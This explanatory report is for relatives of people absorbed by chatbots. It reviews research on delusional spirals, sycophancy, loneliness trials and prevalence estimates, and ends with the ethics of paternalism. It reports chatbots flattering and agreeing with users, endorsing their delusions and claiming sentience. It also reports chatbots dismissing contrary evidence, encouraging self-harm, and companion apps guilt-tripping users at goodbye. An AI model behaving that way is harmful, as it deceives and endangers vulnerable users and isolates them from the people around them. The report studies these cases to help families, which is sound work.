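# What family and friends can ethically do when someone is absorbed by a chatbot

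## How a person becomes absorbed by a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which more than 900 million people were using each week by February 2026, according to the company's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Much of this use is practical, but some people also use chatbots for company or comfort. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health.

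A person is absorbed by a chatbot once it takes up so much of their time, trust or affection that other people notice a change in how they live. The term covers everything from cases that need no response to cases that end in hospital, and it is not a diagnosis. Outsiders are people other than the user and the chatbot company who might step in, usually relatives, partners or friends, and sometimes clinicians.

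### Three forms that overlap

Some people rely on a chatbot for emotional support. They take their worries to it, ask it to make decisions for them and feel calmer afterwards. Others form a romantic attachment to the chatbot itself or to a character it plays. A companion chatbot is any chatbot that serves as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose.

A third group develops a false belief over a long exchange with the chatbot. The user might believe that the software is conscious, or that the two of them have discovered a new physics. Researchers call this process a delusional spiral, in which replies from both the user and the chatbot strengthen the belief.

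One form of absorption can lead to another. One user whose logs Moore and colleagues read began by asking for career advice, moved on to spiritual life and romance, and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. Another was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a recurring character and fell in love after the chatbot produced love letters. A person can love a chatbot without being mistaken about what it is, and whether the attachment does harm is a separate question. The love begins to involve a false belief when the user becomes sure that the software loves them back.

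### How a conversation deepens

Most reported cases start with innocuous everyday use, according to the review *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026). Eugene Torres, an accountant whose case opens a paper on delusional spirals, began by using a chatbot for office tasks.

Next, the person tends to share more personal things. Someone who first asked about a work email may ask about their boss, then about their marriage. The product's design makes this easier. Au Yeung and colleagues cite an experiment in which a generated voice, and the use of "I" instead of "the system", raised people's trust in a chatbot.

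The chatbot then typically restates what the user wrote, approves of it and makes it sound more important. When one user wondered whether being unable to feel stillness might keep an AI from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

Memory and constant availability keep the exchange going. A chatbot computes each reply from the conversation so far, and many products also carry stored details from one conversation to the next, so a belief that went unchallenged on Monday is part of the input for Tuesday's replies. Some of the users whom Moore and colleagues studied devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot between sessions. Users can also keep talking at any hour, past the point where a friend would tire or object. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes endless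 attention and reassurance without the pushback that a human confidant would typically give.

People have less contact with others as the chatbot takes up more of their day. Au Yeung and colleagues describe people who withdraw from human company and socialise intensely with the AI, while their sleep, work and relationships suffer. Fewer people are then left to disagree with the user, who may take any remaining objections to the chatbot. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from personal contacts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

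This sequence is a composite, and Au Yeung and colleagues assembled their version from press stories, case reports and their own clinical judgement. Nobody has yet followed a large group of ordinary users over time to see how many stop at each stage, though presumably most do stop.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

A model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user is called sycophancy, and it comes at least partly from training. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Au Yeung and colleagues report that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not those answers are accurate. Training therefore rewards the model for agreeing. In one test on mathematics and medical questions, models changed a correct answer to match the user's mistaken one about 15% of the time.

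People don't have to be gullible to be misled this way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a user who weighs every piece of evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even this ideal reasoner could spiral into confident false belief when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the spiralling but did not eliminate it, since a speaker can still mislead by choosing which truths to mention. The model shows that such spiralling is possible but does not measure how often it happens to real people.

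Newer chatbots do better, but to varying degrees. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 users who had experienced delusions. The original replies had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, 86.2% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, did so 15.6% of the time, and a version of xAI's Grok about 70%. These figures exaggerate the improvement because the researchers had chosen the excerpts for their bad replies. When they reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies, it showed delusional behaviour only 50.3% of the time. Replies were also worse in longer conversations. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

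### The Stanford study of 19 users

Most of what is known about what is said in these conversations comes from logs collected by Moore and colleagues, a team based largely at Stanford University. From September 2025 to January 2026, they ran a survey that invited people who felt a chatbot had harmed them to upload their chats. More logs came through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences, and journalists referred some participants. Allan Brooks, a former user who had been through a spiral, helped make introductions. The team excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no evidence of delusion, which left 19 users, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages, mostly with GPT-4o.

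Nobody could label that many messages by hand. The researchers read samples, drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do, and had a Google language model score every message against them. The percentages below are averages across the participants:

- Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 29.4% of theirs.
- Chatbots implied or claimed to be sentient in 21.2% of their messages.
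- Chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.
- Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within three messages and 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from either side. Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages, each checked by two researchers. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

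Some of these counts are more reliable than others. In a check of 560 messages, human readers confirmed about 61% of the labels the language model had applied. They confirmed 13 of 14 labels for claimed sentience but only 4 of 13 for grand significance, so the 37.5% figure for grand significance is probably too high.

A more basic limit is that the logs came from users, or their relatives, who had already concluded that the chatbot had done harm and were willing to hand over intimate records. People still in a spiral would rarely volunteer, and people whose long chats did them good had no reason to. The study therefore cannot show how common spirals are. It also has no harmless conversations for comparison, so it cannot show which features distinguish the harmful ones. It lacks diagnoses and, often, the user's full chat history.

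### How many people are affected

The most widely cited estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI defined three kinds of worrying conversation, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and looked for matching conversations in its own traffic. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
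|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows cannot be added up, since one person may appear in more than one. They count signs in text, not diagnoses, and do not show that ChatGPT caused anything. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, then among a million people the test will flag 99 of the 100 who have the condition and almost 10,000 who do not. The system will also miss people who say nothing explicit. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that no outside body has validated the figures.

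The same rates applied to the 900 million weekly users in February 2026 would put 630,000 people in the psychosis or mania category and 1.35 million in each of the other two. But OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods and users changed.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and evidence of actual distortion in 0.048%. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or 0.013%. In Denmark, researchers at Aarhus University found 38 cases of apparent harm in the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental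 illness, Neuroscience News reported. Both patient counts are probably low, because a case appears only if a clinician recorded the chatbot use. These studies measure different things, but they all suggest that severe cases are a very small share of use. None gives a rate for absorption as a whole.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions, and what to call them

People have long built delusions around new technology. In 1919, a psychoanalyst described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was persecuting them. Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers what a person says, and psychiatrists disagree about how much that matters. A chatbot might cause delusions in someone who was well, or amplify delusions that were already forming. It might also simply attract people who are becoming ill, who often withdraw from others and would have grown worse anyway.

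The Vanderbilt records suggest that chatbots amplify existing symptoms more often than they cause new ones. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients, was only the subject of the delusion in 6, and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3. Although 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, few came to the chatbot without earlier difficulties, since 25 had already taken psychiatric medication and 24 had been in outpatient treatment. The researchers worked from clinicians' notes and used categories that nobody has clinically validated.

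The result fits an older view of psychosis, in which an event triggers it in someone already vulnerable. The head of psychiatry at Michigan Medicine compares the chatbot to a strong drug or a romantic breakup.

Chat logs suggest that users and chatbots influence each other's delusional messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from 19 users in the Stanford project, using a statistical model in which each delusional message pushes later messages towards delusion, an effect that fades over time. A version that let the chatbot influence the user fitted the logs far better than one that did not. The user's influence on the chatbot was at first about four and a half times stronger than the chatbot's on the user, but it faded faster. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. Users tended to set off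 sharp rises in delusion, which chatbots then tended to sustain.

This does not prove that the chatbot is the cause. Sleeplessness or a developing illness could shape both what the person writes and how the chatbot replies, and an experiment that fed people's delusions would be unethical. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford have planned a study that compares patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which should at least help show whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. For now, the best-supported explanation is that chatbots amplify problems in people who were already vulnerable. It is also possible that they cause new illness in healthy people, but this is poorly documented.

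This is why the name is disputed. The popular label "AI psychosis" implies a cause that nobody has established. It also fits the symptoms badly, since the reported cases mostly involve delusions and rarely hallucinations or disordered thought. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom. Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside intensive chatbot use, and *The Parallel Consultation* also treats that term as a description rather than an established diagnosis. A formal diagnosis might help doctors recognise cases and regulators count them, but it might also add stigma, duplicate existing categories and draw attention away from mania or dependence.

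### Who notices first

Much of the evidence on these cases comes from people around the user. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, 90 of them from someone other than the user. Forty of those 90 came from parents, siblings or children, 27 from partners and 8 from friends.

The study's findings suggest why someone at home would often be the first to notice the trouble, although it did not record who was. In 40.5% of the reports, the user had lost insight, meaning that they could no longer recognise their beliefs as a symptom and so had no reason to tell anyone that something was wrong. A partner or parent can notice lost sleep (15.7%) and compulsive use (13.0%) without reading the messages. In published case reports, parents noticed growing secrecy and evenings spent alone with a chatbot, or found thousands of messages after confiscating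 a phone.

Relatives see the person's behaviour but seldom the conversation, while the company has the conversation but knows little about the person's life. Relatives can also be wrong. The 90 people who responded to the survey were already convinced of the harm, and the survey could not count families who mistook a harmless habit for an illness or who noticed nothing.

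## Telling harmful absorption from a harmless attachment

Before relatives decide whether to step in, they have to judge whether the chatbot is doing harm. Changes in the rest of the person's life are more informative than the hours spent on it, which are only a rough guide. Someone can talk to a companion chatbot every evening and keep their job, their friends and a clear idea of what the software is, while one piece of bad advice can seriously harm someone else.

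### Four levels of concern

The sorting below is original to this report. No clinical body has adopted it and nobody has tested it, so a family can use it to decide how worried to be, but not to diagnose anyone.

| Level | What defines it | Signs that others can see |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | The chatbot takes up a lot of time, but the person can put it down and the rest of life holds up | Talks about it often and openly; sleep, work, spending, medication and friendships are much as before |
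| Dependence | The person has lost some control over the use, or carries on despite costs they recognise | Failed attempts to cut down; late nights; slipping work; cancelled plans; hidden use or spending; distress when the service is down |
| Fixed false belief | The person is certain of something false, evidence does not move them, and they act on it | Claims of a mission, a great discovery or a secret bond; savings or a job given up for it; medication stopped because of it; doubters treated as enemies |
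| Emergency | Serious harm could be hours or days away, whatever the cause | Talk of suicide; threats or weapons; days with almost no sleep; confusion; not eating or drinking; abruptly stopping a medicine that is dangerous to stop |

A case belongs at the highest level that fits. A person can stay at heavy use for years, or reach an emergency without passing through dependence, so the levels are not stages. Below the emergency level, a single sign means little, because most people have had a bad month at work or cancelled on a friend. Several changes that began together are stronger evidence.

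Trouble controlling use separates dependence from heavy use. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* similarly distinguishes compulsive from intensive use. It classes use as intensive if it filled most waking hours, or if the person had repeated sessions that ran overnight or for eight hours or more. It classes use as compulsive only if the person had trouble controlling it and also either put it ahead of other activities or continued despite recognising the harm. The product may make use harder to control. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which answered a user's goodbye with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt.

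The third level is harder to judge. The University of Utah's *When False Beliefs Feel Real* (2026) describes delusional disorder as a psychotic disorder marked by one or more fixed false beliefs, so whether a belief is fixed matters as much as whether it is false. Even pairs of raters with clinical experience who read the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A relative who is unsure whether a belief is a delusion can still see what the person is giving up for it.

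### What companion chatbots do for people, and to them

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect. People who chatted for 15 minutes a day over a week also reported feeling less lonely.

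Longer experiments have mostly failed to find a lasting benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. The chatbot improved students' mood, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media reports that loneliness fell by about 2% with the chatbot, the same as with journaling. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of the companion app Replika with 21 days of word games among 183 people and found no significant overall effect on social health. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

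In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The sample numbered 12,365, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The people who chatted enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the others. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. This trial was about 40 times the size of the student trial, so it could detect effects that the smaller one would have missed.

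*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open topics. An early version of the paper reported small advantages for voice, but the revised version found no significant effect from any of the assigned conditions. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how each person had started. The trial doesn't show that longer use caused these differences, because participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may chat more because of it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

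Dependence can grow even as enjoyment fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to produce versions that sought closeness with the user and versions that avoided it. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk briefly with one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the closeness-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people using those versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people using the reserved versions.

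Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers read as an early sign of dependency. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a closeness-seeking version instead of a reserved one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters. These are trends in participants' ratings over a month, and few participants would have met the table's description of dependence.

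In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). They also saw more people in person, and they were still less lonely two weeks after regaining access. Their mood and general well-being did not change. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about taking a companion chatbot away from someone who is attached to it.

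The people in all of these trials were very different from those families worry about. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Most of the trials also told people to chat, whereas an absorbed person has sought the chatbot out. The trials are good evidence about how a modest daily habit affects an ordinary adult, who seems to get a pleasant few minutes and little or no lasting relief from loneliness. They cannot show how eight hours a day affects someone who is already unwell.

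Surveys follow people who chose their own chatbots, but they are worse than experiments at separating cause from effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and about a quarter of those had stopped using the service. People who were more socially engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with other people had lower well-being. After the researchers accounted for in-person contact, the link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer significant. This suggests that a family should pay more attention to whether the person still sees people than to how fond they are of the chatbot.

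Loneliness can also come before chatbot use. Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people in the study were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so may have made them lonelier.

Averages also hide differences between users. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews evidence that effects vary with age, attachment style and pattern of use. Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in isolated people, but heavy, dependent use is most likely to deepen loneliness in people with little human support. Isolated people may therefore have both the most to gain and the most to lose. Some people seem to be helped and harmed at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use.

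Romantic partnerships with chatbots are less well studied than companionship in general. Long-term studies of Replika users, which *Irresponsible Counselors* also cites, found that many saw the chatbot as a friend and a source of support, while some became strongly dependent and struggled to disengage or grieved when the company changed it. In the Character.AI survey, only 3.6% of the 331 people still using chatbots (about 12 people) described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner. Such evidence is still too limited to show whether having a chatbot partner is, on average, good or bad for people.

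### Nine people who had been through a spiral

The trials provide little evidence about delusional spirals, and the best accounts come from people looking back on them. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality while using a general-purpose chatbot. The interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each.

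Participants described the familiar move from practical tasks to more personal conversation, which for some led to romance or a belief that the chatbot was sentient. They also described working intensely with the chatbot on a technical project or a sweeping theory. The chatbot praised this work, and some participants came to treat the chatbot as an "intellectual authority". Some then acted on their beliefs by publicising their work, contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. They also lost sleep and money and strained their relationships.

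The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), reports that participants rejected the concerns of people around them, including family members, but gives no count. One participant refused to stop using chatbots because they were "too productive with them", and another tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

The researchers recruited from an online community for people who had been through spirals, so every participant had already decided that something had gone wrong. In that group, the worried relatives look right in hindsight. But a contented person with a harmless attachment would also tell their family to stop worrying, so a rebuff alone is not evidence of delusion.

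How the person tests the belief may be more revealing. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer who went to a beach to meet a soulmate ChatGPT had invented. Small had repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the soulmate was real, and it insisted that she was. Chad Nicholls, who has a background in coding, spent six months on a therapy chatbot that failed whenever he tested it. He also asked ChatGPT whether his project was real, and it told him it was. Both could still doubt what they believed, but they checked their doubts with the chatbot that had misled them.

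### How observers get it wrong

Many people find the idea of loving a chatbot repellent or sad, and relatives can easily mistake that reaction for evidence of harm. The behaviour is fairly ordinary. Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their UK participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. At the end of the month, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The feeling that an AI is conscious is also common. The same paper cites global surveys in which a third of people had felt this. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard-affiliated hospital, told CBS News that ascribing sentience to a chatbot is a sign to "maybe take a break". That is sensible advice to a user, but the feeling is too common to place someone at the third level of concern by itself.

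Family and friends can check their reaction for disgust by imagining the same facts with a more familiar pastime. If a man spent two hours every night writing to a penfriend or painting model soldiers, and slept and worked as before, his family would probably leave him alone. They would worry if he had stopped going to work, whatever the hobby was.

A wife whose husband now tells his troubles to a chatbot has suffered a real loss, but she may not notice how hurt she is and may describe that loss as his decline. In the 185 reports of harm, relatives and friends mentioned isolation in 84.4% of their accounts, and users in 30.5% of theirs. Users who had lost insight may not have noticed how far they had withdrawn. The relatives' cases may also have been more severe, and the form asked relatives about isolation directly. But some relatives may have meant that the person had withdrawn from them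 specifically. A friend or colleague outside the household can often say whether the person has pulled away from everyone or only from one unhappy relationship.

News stories make the worst outcome of chatbot absorption seem likely. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 article entries with full information on severity, 57.4% concerned a death by suicide, and only one of 61 drew on police or medical records. When readers know how a case ended, the person's late nights with a chatbot look like warning signs, but news stories rarely cover the many people who have the same late nights and come to no harm.

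The most serious mistake is to blame the chatbot for a problem that has another cause. Someone may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, or prefer it to their spouse because the marriage was already failing. Mania can cause sleeplessness, grand plans and reckless spending, and a person in that state may well spend all night typing. In a study of ten adults with a first episode of psychosis, led by Ritunnano (2026) and summarised in Nautilus, delusions often followed years of painful relationships and then a major upheaval, such as a breakup or a rejection. Ten people are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding is a reason to ask what was happening in the person's life before they started using the chatbot.

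Relatives may not know whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. They suspected a new mental illness in 58.9% of their reports, compared with 31.6% of users' reports about themselves. Yet 54.7% of those users reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The form did not ask relatives about earlier diagnoses, so the two groups cannot be compared on that point, but some relatives may well have mistaken an old illness for a new one. It can help to write down the dates when the person's sleep, spending and chatbot use each changed. The order of events matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding how urgently to act. A person who has hardly slept for four days needs help whether or not the chatbot started it, but taking away the chatbot will not treat mania or repair a marriage.

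### Three cases

The three people below are invented, but their situations resemble reported ones.

A 74-year-old widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening and calls it his girlfriend, which appals his daughter. He still plays cards on Thursdays, sees his neighbours, sleeps well and can afford the subscription. When his daughter asks, he says he knows it is a program and that the evenings are easier.

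On these facts, this is heavy use that isn't harming him. He has kept the in-person contact that mattered most in the Character.AI survey. The trials that found no lasting benefit mostly tested people unlike him, and the UBC researchers suggest that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated older people. In a New York pilot that Osmonbekov describes, nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though a pilot is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. His daughter would have more reason to worry if he started skipping cards to stay in with the chatbot, hid what he spent or couldn't get through an evening when the service was down, since these would point to dependence. If he began preparing the house for the girlfriend's arrival, he would be at the third level.

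A 41-year-old engineer believes that he and a chatbot have found a new source of energy. For three weeks he has slept about four hours a night. He has stopped answering his manager, emailed two government agencies and told his wife that she is too conventional to understand.

His wife may be unable to judge the physics, but she can ask how he is checking it. An engineer with a sound idea normally wants a competent colleague to look for flaws and takes a failed test seriously. If he shows the work only to the chatbot and treats each objection as proof that the work is important, the case fits the third level. Technical skill is little protection. Nicholls was comfortable with new technology, but he too was up until 2 a.m. and back at his computer by 6.

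Loss of sleep is the most urgent sign. A man who sleeps four hours and is exhausted may be overworking. If he sleeps four hours but feels wonderful, talks fast and has started to spend heavily, he may be manic, and his discovery in physics may be a symptom. Relatives and friends reported mania in 12.2% of their accounts and users in 5.3% of theirs, perhaps because people rarely feel ill when they are manic. Even if his physics is sound, it is an emergency if he almost stops sleeping, becomes convinced that someone is coming for him or makes threats.

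A 29-year-old woman has taken a daily medicine for years. She tells her sister that she stopped taking it last week after a chatbot agreed that she no longer needed it. She uses the chatbot for perhaps half an hour a day, and she seems well.

The woman who stopped her medicine would barely count as absorbed by hours of use, and she may have no delusion, only misplaced trust. How urgent her situation is depends mainly on the medicine. Suddenly stopping insulin or an epilepsy drug can be dangerous within days or even hours, so that would be an emergency even though nothing looks wrong yet. Stopping an antipsychotic or lithium may cause no visible change for weeks before the illness returns. If the medicine is a hay fever tablet, her sister could reasonably let the matter drop. Her sister therefore needs to find out which drug it is, when she last took it and whether the prescriber knows.

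The sister should also ask why the woman stopped taking her pills. The woman may have wanted to stop for months because of side effects, and the chatbot may only have agreed with her. An adult who understands the decision is generally entitled to refuse treatment, even if refusing is unwise. If she stopped because the chatbot had told her that the pills were suppressing her gift, she would be at the third level at least. Her sister would probably not have known about the advice unless the woman had mentioned it. In the 185 reports, 21.1% of users said that a chatbot had encouraged harm, but only 1.1% of the relatives and friends did.

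## When interfering with an adult's choices is justified

A wife can be correct that a chatbot is harming her husband and still have no right to take his phone away. Adults are entitled to do many things that are bad for them, and usually the people close to them may only object. Interfering with someone for their own good is called paternalism. Most philosophical arguments about it concern what a state may do to its citizens, so they need some adjustment to apply to families.

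### Mill's unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill set out the best-known case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that society may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. When a person's conduct affects nobody else, Mill allows others to advise, instruct, persuade or avoid him, but not compel him.

Mill then imagines someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone nearby may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this hardly infringes the walker's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, "and he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, bystanders may warn the walker but not stop him, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk.

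Mill makes exceptions for children, for the delirious and for anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". His "absorption" is much narrower than absorption in a chatbot, because someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot may be able to reflect perfectly well.

The harm principle allows others to interfere when an absorbed person's actions harm someone else. Mill sees no tyranny in forcing a man to support his children. A husband who puts the family's savings into a project he devised with a chatbot also harms others, so his wife may move her share out of his reach without proving anything about his state of mind.

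Mill also denies that every free choice deserves respect. He would not enforce a contract in which a man sold himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom once to lose it for good. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill, one from the good consequences of leaving people alone and one from the absolute value of free choice. He argues that the consequences support only a presumption against interfering, and that even the value of free choice leaves room for some paternalism. The slavery example gives a worried family little justification for interfering, though, because someone devoted to a chatbot can usually still give it up.

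### Feinberg's voluntary choices

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* (1973), Joel Feinberg turns Mill's exceptions into a general rule, now known as soft paternalism. It allows interference only when a choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Feinberg rejects hard paternalism, which would also override fully voluntary choices, to protect autonomy, a person's standing to run their own life by their own judgement.

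Choices can be more or less voluntary. Compulsion, misinformation, excitement, clouded judgement and poor reasoning all make them less so. Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg's later work requires only that a choice be "voluntary enough", a standard that rises with the size and permanence of the possible harm. An exhausted man's decision to buy a month's subscription may therefore be voluntary enough even if a decision to resign from his job would not be.

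Feinberg illustrates the rule with a patient, Mr Roe, who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. In one version, Roe wrongly believes the drug is safe. Like someone who mistakes arsenic for salt, he isn't choosing to harm himself, so the doctor may refuse. In another, Roe says he wants the harm. This is so strange that others may presume something is wrong with him until the evidence shows otherwise. In the version Feinberg finds hardest, Roe knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg would let him have the drug unless the risk is extreme.

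An inventor who spends his savings because a chatbot told him his machine works is like the Roe who thinks the drug is safe. If he says the machine will probably fail but he has never been happier, he is like the Roe who wants the pleasure. His family may see exactly the same behaviour in both cases, so they have to ask him why he is spending the money.

### Decision-making capacity

Doctors and courts ask a narrower question, which is whether someone has the capacity to make a particular decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes four abilities that a patient needs in order to accept or refuse treatment:

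- expressing a choice
- understanding the relevant facts
- appreciating that those facts apply to oneself
- reasoning with them

People with delusions can understand what they are told without appreciating that it applies to them. The entry describes an elderly woman who could repeat her surgeons' warning that her gangrenous feet might kill her, yet talked about what she would do once her feet had healed.

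A person's capacity can vary from one decision to the next and from hour to hour. Neither a diagnosis nor an unusual choice proves that someone lacks capacity, because the test is how they reach the decision. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues, 2020) concluded that up to three-quarters of psychiatric patients may have the capacity to make medical decisions. In one of the 11 reviews it covered, 45% of patients in psychiatric settings lacked capacity, compared with 34% in other medical settings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

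If a chatbot has misinformed someone, their choice can fall well short of voluntary even when they have full mental capacity. A relative can correct the misinformation but has no authority to declare the person incapable.

### The argument for stepping in

The case for overriding an adult's choice for their own good can be stated as five premises:

1. Serious harm to the person is likely.
2. The choice that leads to it is not sufficiently voluntary.
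3. The proposed measure will probably help.
4. Nothing less restrictive would do.
5. This outsider is entitled to act.

Family and friends have to justify each measure separately. Hiding the car keys overnight may be justified even when confiscating a laptop is not.

Under Feinberg's account of risk, judging the premise about harm means asking how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely the person is to get what they want, how much it matters to them, and whether they could get it more safely. Relatives tend to notice the harm and overlook what the person gains. Feinberg gives the example of a heart patient who risks a fatal attack by continuing to work hard because he hopes to achieve something important. Nobody else can say how much that achievement matters to him, or how much a chatbot's company matters to a lonely woman.

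A family can meet this objection by counting as harm only the loss of things people need for almost any kind of life. Arneson lists what Feinberg called welfare interests, including life, health, a working mind and a minimum of money. An untreated illness or an emptied bank account clearly qualifies, but embarrassment does not. Slower harms such as loneliness are real, but the average effects found in trials are too small to justify overriding anyone's choices.

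### Whether flattery undermines a choice

Flattery from a product designed to hold attention seems to make the user's choice less free. Mill considered a similar argument about gambling houses, that people should be able to choose without "the arts of persons who stimulate their inclinations for interested purposes". He thought this argument had considerable force but declined to say whether it justified punishing the owner while the gambler went free.

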